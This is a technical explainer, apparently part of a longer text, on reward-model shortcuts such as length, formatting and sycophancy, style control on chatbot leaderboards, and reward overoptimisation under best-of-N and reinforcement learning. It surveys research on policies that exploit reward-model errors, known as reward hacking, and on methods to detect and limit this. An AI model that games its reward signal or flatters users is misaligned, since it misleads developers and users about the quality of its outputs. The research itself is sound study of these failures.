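Scalar models and comparators learn from the same judgments, so either can learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training comparisons but aren't what the developer wants judges to reward. The best-studied example is length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several others that a program can count, including paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and the overlap between the words in the response and the question. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, add politeness and sycophancy (agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right). Signs of which chatbot wrote a response are also shortcuts.

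### Two origins

Judges may like the feature itself. Suppose the laundry company shows judges two answers with the same advice, one of them padded, and 60% choose the padded one. The margin of 0.41 in favour of padding then reflects what the judges like, and collecting more judgments from the same people will only make the estimate more precise.

The feature may also just be correlated with quality in the data. Suppose judges consider only how careful the advice is and pick the more careful answer 90% of the time. If the more careful answer is also the longer one in 80% of pairs, the longer answer wins 74% of all comparisons. A model given only length would learn a margin of 1.05 for the longer answer. A model that measured care perfectly would give length no weight, because length adds no information once care is known. Real reward models fall in between, because a network can measure length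 easily but care only roughly.

A developer can tell the two origins apart by keeping an answer's content fixed and changing its length or style. If judges split evenly between the padded and unpadded versions but the reward model scores the padded one higher, the bias didn't come from the judges' taste. The test depends on the rewrite changing nothing else, and a language model that shortens an answer may also change its tone. One correction, which Srivastava and colleagues credit to Reber and colleagues, is to compare two rewrites instead of a rewrite and an original. The developer has a language model shorten the long answer and then lengthen the result, so that both versions share the model's style.

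### Style control on chatbot leaderboards

On a fixed list with free scores, the bias affects only the listed candidates, and the operator can estimate it and subtract it. In 2024 the organisation that ran Chatbot Arena did this by adding style features to the Bradley-Terry fit, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. The model becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma\big(r_A-r_B+\gamma\cdot z\big),$$

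where $z$ lists the differences in style between the two answers and $\gamma$ holds one weight for each feature. The features are the answer's length and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each difference is a share of the total, so answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by a third, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 2%. A last step puts the features on a common scale. The scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ then estimate how the chatbots would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

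Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. A one-unit advantage in length on the common scale would raise a chatbot's chance of winning an otherwise even match from 50% to 56%. When LMSYS left length out of the fit, the weight on lists rose to 0.111 and the weight on bold text to 0.056, so most of the apparent effect of lists and bold text in that fit came from their correlation with length.

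Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built from people's ordinary conversations. The chat application occasionally shows users a second, anonymous reply next to the one from the chatbot they are using. Replies 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and replies 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Scale AI controlled for length, formatting and loading time.

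| Leaderboard | Chatbot | Rank without controls | Rank with all controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, 2024 | Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| LMSYS, 2024 | GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| LMSYS, 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| LMSYS, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Scale AI, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 |
| Scale AI, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 8 |
| Scale AI, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Scale AI, 2025 | GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 |

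Several chatbots can share a rank. Most of the leading chatbots moved only a few places, while some smaller models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers fell much further.

Users on Scale AI's platform also preferred replies that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may interpret a longer wait as a sign of careful thought. A reward model's input doesn't include loading time, so a model trained on these votes could learn this preference only through features of the text that correlate with slow loading.

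Tone matters less than length. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort Chatbot Arena answers into five tones, then added tone and the number of emojis to the fit. Length still had a weight of 0.238, while the weights on tone ran from −0.043 for negative answers to 0.029 for very positive ones. Emojis had almost no effect. Before any adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which the researchers attribute to users who ask a chatbot to insult them as a joke. Adding tone to the style controls lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and raised Claude 3.7.

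### What the adjustment can and can't separate

Style control works because each chatbot's answers vary in length from prompt to prompt. If one chatbot always answered in 800 tokens and another always answered in 200, it would be impossible to tell from votes between them how much of the first one's lead came from length.

The estimate is also observational. LMSYS points out that a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better, so the weight on length includes part of the value of the explanation, and the adjusted ranking penalises chatbots that explain their reasoning. The operator also has to decide what counts as style. A list of steps may be easier to follow than a paragraph, and a user who prefers it for that reason isn't making a mistake.

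The size of the effect also depends on the task. In August 2025 the same leaderboard, now called Arena, found that style affected answers with web search differently from ordinary chat answers, so it went back to the plain Bradley-Terry fit for that category, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from comparisons that it inserts into ongoing conversations. Voters there favoured the answer on the left, and chatbots from the same company as the earlier replies had an advantage, so Arena added a feature to the fit for each bias.

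Automated benchmarks use a similar adjustment. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) used regression to adjust for answer length in a test where a language model compares chatbots' answers. The adjusted results matched the Chatbot Arena ranking more closely, and developers could no longer gain as much by making answers longer. The closer match is imperfect evidence that the adjustment works, because Chatbot Arena votes also favour longer answers.

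### The same bias inside a reward model

A reward model that has learned to favour length will give a higher score to any padded answer, whether or not a judge ever saw a similar one. Best-of-N then tends to pick padded answers, and policy optimisation trains the chatbot to write them.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports four tests on reward models that developers had trained to have no length bias. The rank correlation between reward and response length still ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. After a correction to the rewards, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.50 and did not fall in any test. The correlation alone doesn't prove a bias, since longer answers can be better.

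There is less evidence on agreement with the user, and some of it concerns how agreement is related to other shortcuts. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) collected 14,375 replies from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where other Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. Replies that sided with the poster were 125 characters shorter on average than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. When the researchers asked the models for only a verdict, the difference shrank to 15 characters and was not statistically significant.

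This is probably because telling someone they were wrong takes more explanation than agreeing with them. The study measures what language models write, not how much judges or reward models favour agreement. But it implies that penalising length may also make a chatbot more likely to take the user's side.

### Changing the training pairs

One remedy is to balance the data so that length no longer predicts the winner. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) credits Singhal and colleagues with proposing this in 2024. In the example where judges care only about careful advice, the longer answer wins 74 of every 100 pairs, so the developer would discard 48 of those 74 pairs.

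Discarding pairs in this way can create the opposite bias. Before balancing, the more careful answer won 90% of the time whether it was longer or shorter. Because the developer discarded only wins by longer answers, the more careful answer now wins 96% of the time when it is shorter but only 76% when it is longer. A model that measured care perfectly would now penalise length by 1.05, the same amount by which a model given only length would have rewarded it before balancing.

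Pairing answers of about the same length avoids this problem, because length then can't explain any of the judges' choices and the developer doesn't have to select pairs by their outcome. But the data then contain no information about length, so the developer must add pairs that show padding doesn't make an answer better.

Counterfactual augmentation creates such pairs. Srivastava and colleagues call their version Crome. A language model first lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to make one of those qualities better or worse, and the better version becomes the chosen response. Crome also takes existing pairs of answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. If answers A and B about wine stains follow a question about tax returns, neither is any use, so Crome labels the pair a tie. For a tie, the loss is

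$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(m)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-m),$$

which is lowest when the margin $m$ is zero. Training therefore pushes the model to ignore B's extra length on a question that neither answer addresses. Finally, Crome keeps only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. It was also more robust than the baselines on reWordBench, which rewrites responses without changing their meaning, and it improved best-of-N selection at every N tested.

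The main attraction of this method is that nobody has to name the shortcuts in advance, because the ties cover every difference between two answers, including those no one has noticed. But a network could learn to give flat scores to off-topic answers and still reward length in relevant ones. The results on reWordBench suggest that Crome does more than learn flat scores for off-topic answers. The method also depends on what the language model treats as quality, because the same model lists the qualities and writes the improved versions.

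### Filtering out information that doesn't predict preferences

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, limit how much the reward model can know about a response. Their method, InfoRM, compresses the text into a representation $Z$ before scoring it, and training aims to maximise

$$I(Z;\text{label})-\eta\,I(Z;\text{text}).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable tells you about another, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the compression. The first term rewards keeping information that predicts the judge's choice, and the second penalises keeping anything else. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, policies trained with InfoRM consistently did better than those trained with a standard reward model.

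This kind of filter suits features that have little to do with the label, such as a rare phrase that happened to appear in a few chosen responses. It is less suited to shortcuts like length, which by definition predict the label. Length also takes very little information to store, so the compression penalty puts almost no pressure on the network to drop it.

InfoRM can also help detect exploitation of the reward model during training. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model lay far from the starting model's responses in the compressed representation. Miao and colleagues flag a response when a distance that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, assuming the representations follow a multivariate normal distribution. They also penalise large distances as an alternative to the usual KL penalty. A chatbot that has improved a great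 deal will also write responses unlike the starting model's, so a distant response isn't necessarily bad.

### Correcting the score

A developer can also correct the reward itself. The simplest method is to subtract a penalty for each token. Another method, ODIN, splits the reward into a quality part and a length part and discards the length part when training the policy. Developers sometimes average several reward models, but *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* notes that the models often share errors, which averaging doesn't remove.

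Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO. Without a penalty, the policy's accuracy and stated confidence stayed at the starting model's level. With the strongest penalty, average response length fell from 204 tokens to 170. Average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. The chance that a correct answer came with more confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Neither accuracy on a multiple-choice test nor the measure of sycophancy changed significantly.

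The researchers suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, since caveats take up space. They call the effect reward bias substitution. In a simplified model, both features follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation in the starting model's responses is $\rho$. Lowering the reward for one unit of length by $a$ then changes the policy's average confidence by

$$-\frac{\rho\,a}{\beta},$$

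where β is the strength of the KL penalty. If $\rho$ is −0.3, because shorter responses tend to sound more confident, then with $a = 1$ and β at 0.5, confidence rises by 0.6 standard deviations. The reward for confidence itself hasn't changed. The policy simply moves towards short responses, which tend to be confident ones.

The experiment used one small policy and one reward model, and that reward model may be unusually easy to exploit. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten reward models on the response pairs on which two of the models disagreed most. The experiment's reward model agreed with a stronger language model's verdict on 24.9% of its pairs, the lowest rate of the ten.

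Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections on five reward models. One fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. On general instructions, this cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts pooled. Within each prompt, however, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter responses after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On school mathematics problems, the same correction left all five models favouring longer responses.

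The overall correlation is misleading because it also reflects the arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards. Only the correlation within prompts matters for best-of-N and policy optimisation.

Checking a corrected reward model on a fixed set of test responses isn't enough to predict how training with it will turn out. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with four cases that share the same rewards, correction and test data but start training from different language models. Any score computed on the test data is therefore the same in all four. Training improves the policy in two cases, and in the other two it leaves the policy no better or makes it worse. In one case of each pair, training also amplifies another shortcut.

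A survey of 30 published remedies found that none reported the evidence needed to rule out these side effects, and none measured the confidence of the trained policy's responses. The same paper recommends running best-of-N or policy optimisation with at least two different starting models, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality.

Style control on a leaderboard avoids this problem because the ranking doesn't change how the chatbots write. It needs a fixed list of chatbots, since the fit gives each one a score after accounting for style. Subtracting a length effect from a reward model's score works on any text, but this kind of correction covers only features that someone has identified, and the estimate may no longer hold once the policy's responses change. Matched pairs, counterfactual augmentation and InfoRM don't need a list of candidates, but all three depend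 on training pairs that resemble the text the policy will write.

### Which failures the two settings share

| Where it occurs | Failure | Fixed list | Open-ended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Preferences that no set of scores can match, including cycles | Some majorities disagree with the ranking | Same problem, harder to detect with one vote per pair |
| Both | Order of presentation | Voters may favour the answer on the left | Comparators may favour one position, and human labels can carry the same bias |
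| Both, worse in open-ended use | Near-duplicates | The operator can remove them | Sampling keeps producing them |
| Both, worse in open-ended use | Length, formatting and tone | A fit with style features can remove much of the effect | The bias applies to every new text |
| Both, worse in open-ended use | Undetermined constants | Arise only between groups that never meet | Arise for every prompt |
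| Both, worse in open-ended use | Traces of who wrote the text | Voters may recognise a chatbot | Can determine the whole reward |
| Fixed list only | Influences outside the text, such as loading time | Can sway votes directly | The reward model can't see them |
| Open-ended use only | Shared weights that reverse a unanimous preference | Can't happen with free scores if every judge compares every pair | Can happen even with complete data |
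| Open-ended use only | Wrong scores for unfamiliar text | Every candidate has its own comparisons | Most texts have none |
| Open-ended use only | Training that seeks out scoring errors | Ranking leaves the candidates unchanged | The policy moves towards overrated responses |

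## Picking the best of a list versus training a model to maximise the score

A reward model with no bias towards length, tone or any other feature would still make random errors. The highest-scoring response tends to be one whose error was in its favour, so it is usually worse than its score suggests. The same happens on a fixed list, where the top-ranked chess player or chatbot has usually had some luck.

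### Why the winner is overrated

Suppose the laundry chatbot writes sixteen answers to a question. Their true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's score for each answer is its true quality plus a random error with the same spread. The highest of the sixteen scores averages 2.50. Because quality and error vary equally, each makes up half of the winner's score on average. With 1,000 answers, the highest score averages 4.58 and the winner's true quality averages 2.29. More candidates raise the winner's average quality, but also how much its score overstates that quality.

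Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. They call the learned score the proxy reward and the better measure that it stands in for the gold reward. If both average zero, and the proxy is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed error, then a response with proxy reward $s$ has an expected gold reward of

$$s\times\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

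This is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Someone ranking a fixed list can correct the overestimate by collecting more comparisons of the top few candidates. Scoring a response again with the same reward model doesn't help, because the model normally gives the same text the same score, with the same error.

### How many candidates make up for poor accuracy

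A developer with a weak reward model could try to compensate by sampling more responses. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many more it would take. They studied AI agents that write machine-learning programs and must choose which ones to run. A 9-billion-parameter model they trained on 5,000 pairs of programs with known test scores picked the better program in 79.4% of held-out pairs. DeepSeek-V3.2, a general-purpose language model, picked the better program 61.5% of the time on the larger collection those pairs came from.

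Their calculation assumes that the candidates' quality and the model's scores follow bell curves with correlation $\rho$. The differences in quality and in score between two candidates then have the same correlation, and they have the same sign with probability $p = \tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. Solving for the correlation gives

$$\rho=\sin\big(\pi(p-\tfrac12)\big).$$

If the standard deviation of quality is $\sigma$, the best-scoring of N candidates beats the average candidate by

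$$\rho\,\sigma\,e_N,$$

where $e_N$ is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. It rises slowly with N and never exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. The table gives the gain in standard deviations of quality.

| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation | Gain, N = 8 | Gain, N = 16 | Gain, N = 907 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61.5% | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.14 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 1.01 | 1.25 | 2.27 |
| 79.4% | 0.80 | 1.14 | 1.41 | 2.56 |
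| 100% | 1 | 1.42 | 1.77 | 3.21 |

The model with 61.5% accuracy needs 907 candidates to match what the model with 79.4% accuracy gets from 8.

The figure of 907 is illustrative, and Lee and colleagues list several reasons why it may not hold in practice. A bell curve has no upper limit, so a large enough sample always contains something better. Real answers can have a limit, because advice about a wine stain can only be improved so far and a solution to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong. A comparator may not have a consistent score for each candidate, since it can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Its accuracy at predicting a noisy winner also differs from its accuracy at predicting which candidate is better on average. The calculation also ignores the resources needed to generate candidates.

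Accuracy also depends on the pairs in the test. A reward model that scores 79% on pairs from many different chatbots will probably do worse on sixteen answers from the same chatbot, because those answers are closer in quality. The most serious problem for text is the assumption that the correlation is as strong among the highest scores as in the middle of the range. In practice, adding candidates often makes the winner worse on average, which could not happen if that assumption were true.

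### When picking the best of N works

Suppose the laundry chatbot gives one bad answer once in a thousand attempts. The reward model gives that answer its highest score and ranks all the others perfectly. About 0.2% of random pairs include the bad answer, so the reward model is about 99.8% accurate on such pairs. The table shows what happens when the company picks the highest-scoring of N answers. The last column is the chance that the chosen answer is better than an ordinary answer from the chatbot.

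| N | Bad answer wins | Win rate against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 93% |
| 31 | 3.1% | 94% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% |

Best-of-N can make any response up to N times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so it can also make a rare error up to N times as common. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, turn this into a general bound. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of random pairs from the base distribution that the reward model puts in the wrong order. Let $\pi^*$ be a better policy whose win rate the developer hopes to match, and $\pi_0$ the base model. Up to a constant factor, best-of-N falls short of $\pi^*$ by at most

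$$N\varepsilon\log\frac1\varepsilon\;+\;\sum_y\max\big(\pi^*(y)-M\pi_0(y),\,0\big),\qquad M=\frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

The first term is the damage from errors, which grows with N. The second is the total amount by which $\pi^*$'s probabilities for responses exceed M times the base model's, and it shrinks as N grows. If $\pi^*$ always gives answer A, which the base model writes 10% of the time, the second term is 0.5 at M = 5 and zero from M = 10 onwards.

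Sriraman and Block also prove that no other method of selecting from the base model's responses can guarantee a much better win rate, so best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor if the developer chooses N well. Earlier work by Huang and colleagues concluded that best-of-N was not optimal, but it measured expected reward instead of win rate and assumed a different kind of reward model error. The choice of measure matters when some mistakes are much worse than others. A win rate counts an answer that tells customers to mix bleach with ammonia as one loss, the same as a slightly wordy answer. A company worried about such dangerous mistakes would want a lower N than the one that maximises the win rate.

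Choosing N well means knowing the error rate, which requires collecting new judgments. Sriraman and Block instead propose choosing at random from the answers whose scores fall in the top $1/M$. In the example, with M at 31, the bad answer's share stays at about 3% however many answers the chatbot writes. The developer still has to choose M, but sampling too many answers no longer makes the results worse.

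### How far each method can move from the base model

We can measure the distance between best-of-N and the base distribution with the KL divergence that policy optimisation uses as its penalty. If $u$ is the share of base responses that score below a given one, best-of-N multiplies that response's probability by $Nu^{N-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

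The KL distance is about 1.8 nats at N = 16 and about 10 nats at N = 60,000, and ties between scores can only lower it. A nat is the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural.

Policy optimisation has no such cap, because its factor $e^{r/\beta}$ grows without limit as the reward rises. Suppose the starting model writes a certain text once in a million attempts, and the reward model scores it 10 points above everything else. With β at 0.5, the best policy writes that text 99.8% of the time, whereas best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a million.

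Real training reaches such texts gradually, because the policy learns only from responses that it samples. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified policy that errors on sufficiently improbable responses have almost no effect over a limited amount of training. The longer the training, the more improbable the responses must be. A policy can also become more likely to write a text after learning to write similar ones. An answer with ten paragraphs of padding may be improbable at the start, but less so once the policy usually writes three paragraphs of it.

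KL is a poor way to compare the two methods, however. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increased KL far more than best-of-N did for the same improvement. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either reward, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal. When they compared the methods at equal proxy reward instead, the results looked much more similar, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

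### Overoptimisation in the 2022 experiments

Overoptimisation begins when raising the proxy reward further stops raising the gold reward or starts to lower it. Measuring this with human raters would take a great many judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to provide the gold reward. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. They then optimised small GPT-3 models against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

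The gold reward rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero gain at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero gain at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

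Larger reward models and more preference data both raised the peak gold reward and delayed its decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller policy's.

Random error alone can't explain the fall in gold reward, because under the formula for an overrated winner it would keep rising with proxy reward. The reward model must also make worse errors on the responses that optimisation favours than on typical ones.

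The same pattern appears in methods that have no separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not prevent the decline.

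### A scaling law for the amount of preference data

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They assume that response quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, that the developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K, and that each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $q$. They prove that the average improvement over the base policy is at most

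$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2qM)\}}.$$

The KL budget limits the improvement because finding rare, excellent responses requires moving far from the base model. Best-of-N comes close to this limit. At N = 16, its KL of 1.8 allows at most 1.92 standard deviations of improvement, and it achieves 1.77 with a perfect reward model.

The size of the dataset limits the improvement. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and about $2qM$ of those are relevant to the current prompt. In this model, the data contain no information about any other response, so even a perfect learner can do no better than pick the best of those $2qM$. If 1% of responses are relevant, 10,000 comparisons allow an improvement of at most 3.3 standard deviations, and a million allow at most 4.5. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-designed dataset can achieve an improvement of the same order as this limit, even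 when judges choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula and so sometimes pick the worse response.

They conclude that developers should increase the KL budget in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. A smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. In the theorem itself, quality levels off rather than falls when the budget is too large, because the learner in the proof estimates each response's expected quality correctly given the data. Real reward models also overrate responses that their training data gives no information about, which the theorem doesn't cover.

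To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They measured the peak gold reward from best-of-N on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. The table shows how well different curves fitted the results for the smallest proxy; an R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Peak gold reward grows with | R², exact labels | R², noisy labels |
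|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| $M$ | 0.571 | 0.537 |

The experiment shows convincingly that returns to data diminish quickly. It is much weaker evidence for a square-root form, since $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy about equally well, though the square root fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies with exact labels.

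Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the datasets ranged from two prompts to 1,000. The gains may therefore come as much from the wider range of prompts as from the larger number of comparisons. The researchers also did not train any policies. Instead, they approximated policy optimisation by reweighting 8,192 responses from the base model by $e^{r/\beta}$, which could not produce text that the base model had not written. The next step they suggest is testing with human preferences and real policy training.

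### An accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

A reward model that ranks every response correctly is the best possible one for best-of-N, since it always picks the best candidate. But training a policy with the same reward model can be very slow. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain why in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*

Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the policy's current average. If the responses that the policy usually writes all score about the same, the updates are tiny, even if the scores are in the right order. Razin and colleagues measure the spread of scores by the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3. Dividing the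 variance by 1,000 therefore multiplies the minimum time by ten. They also construct a reward model that misorders almost every pair but trains the policy quickly, because it scores one good response much higher than all the others.

In their experiments, an existing reward model served as the gold standard and labelled the pairs used to train other reward models. Some pairs contained the starting policy's own responses, and others came from UltraFeedback. The researchers put all the rewards on the same scale and used them to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy.

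| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half the prompts from each source | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold order, scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

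The squeezed reward raised the gold reward more slowly than less accurate models did. In roughly the first two passes through the data, one learned reward model raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward directly did. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell.

Across the six reward models other than the gold reward, the increase in gold reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Six models is a small sample, and the negative correlation depends heavily on the squeezed reward, which the researchers built to make the point. Developers could also partly offset low variance by scaling up all the rewards or raising the learning rate, so the result matters most to those who swap reward models without changing other settings.

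The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the reward model that raised the gold reward most differed from one language model to another.

### Errors that help training

Some wrong scores make training faster. Suppose the laundry chatbot gives a good answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a useless one 50% of the time, with gold rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The average reward is 0.255. In the simplest version of the model that Shang and colleagues analyse, training pushes each answer up or down in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The mediocre answer gets an upward push of 0.120 and the good one 0.007. The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre answer first, and they prove that it can stay near such an answer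 for an arbitrarily long time.

Suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a score of 0. The average drops to 0.01, so the good answer gets a push of 0.0099 and the mediocre one gets −0.0049. The error moves the policy towards the good answer from the start.

The same error would harm best-of-N. A set of sixteen samples contains no good answer 85% of the time. In those cases the reward model would give every sample the same score, so the choice between mediocre and useless answers would be random.

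Shang and colleagues also describe errors that make little difference. If a poor response's score is wrong but still below the policy's starting average, training usually makes that response less likely anyway. Their proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. The benefit also depends on the mediocre answer being more common than the good one at the start, which a developer can't easily check without knowing the gold rewards.

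### Penalising drift

The standard defence against overoptimisation is the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues (2022) found that it had about the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, a stronger penalty raised the proxy reward but left the gold reward unchanged. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* that a KL penalty is too weak for some responses and too strict for others. It lets the policy exploit badly overrated responses that are close to what the starting model writes, and it discourages excellent responses that the starting model rarely writes. The penalty doesn't distinguish unfamiliar responses that the reward model judges accurately from those it judges inaccurately.

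### Lowering uncertain scores

Another approach is to lower the score of any response that the reward model is unsure about. Researchers call this pessimism. The simplest version subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty:

$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,u(x,y),$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, $u$ is the estimated uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. In the example with one bad answer in a thousand, even a small correction would be enough if the estimate singled out the bad answer.

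In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) estimate uncertainty by training a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses. The network predicts well on text like its training data and badly on unusual text, so they use its error to measure uncertainty. They tested the method by having a 3-billion-parameter language model write N answers to each question, with N up to 512. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

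| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3 / 71.5 | 82.6 / 81.1 | 81.3 / 80.3 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5 / 8.5 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 13.6 / 11.9 |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3 / 1.7 | 18.5 / 11.0 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

Caution greatly reduced the decline at large N on school mathematics. The last column shows the results of ignoring the reward model's score and picking the most ordinary-looking response. On the two harder tests, this worked better than using the reward model at all, so the gains there reflect the reward model's poor performance on these questions more than the quality of the combination. Caution can also penalise an answer that is unusual because it is unusually good.

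Xu and colleagues build the pessimism into the reward model. After ordinary training, they train it further to lower the scores of its own best-of-N winners relative to reference responses while still fitting the preference data. If nothing in the data supports an overrated response's high score, that score can fall without making the fit worse. On summaries of Reddit posts, the win rate of best-of-N against human-written summaries rose from 32.0% to 39.2%. A policy trained on the pessimistic reward with no KL penalty performed about as well as or better than the leading alternatives, although it had moved a long way from the training data.

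*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes that a reward model should output a distribution of possible scores for each response. One way to reduce this to a single reward is to take the lowest average score over nearby distributions, adding $\tau$ for each nat of distance from the original. If the scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, the result is $\mu - s^2/(2\tau)$, which again subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty. All these methods depend on the uncertainty estimate, so they don't correct a reward model that is confidently wrong.

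### Using several reward models

Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores, using the disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. The benefit depends on how much of their error they share. In the bell-curve model, a reward model whose errors are as large as the differences in quality is 75% accurate. Averaging four such models with independent errors raises accuracy to 85%. If half of each model's error variance is common to all of them, four models reach only 79%, and adding more cannot raise accuracy above 80%.

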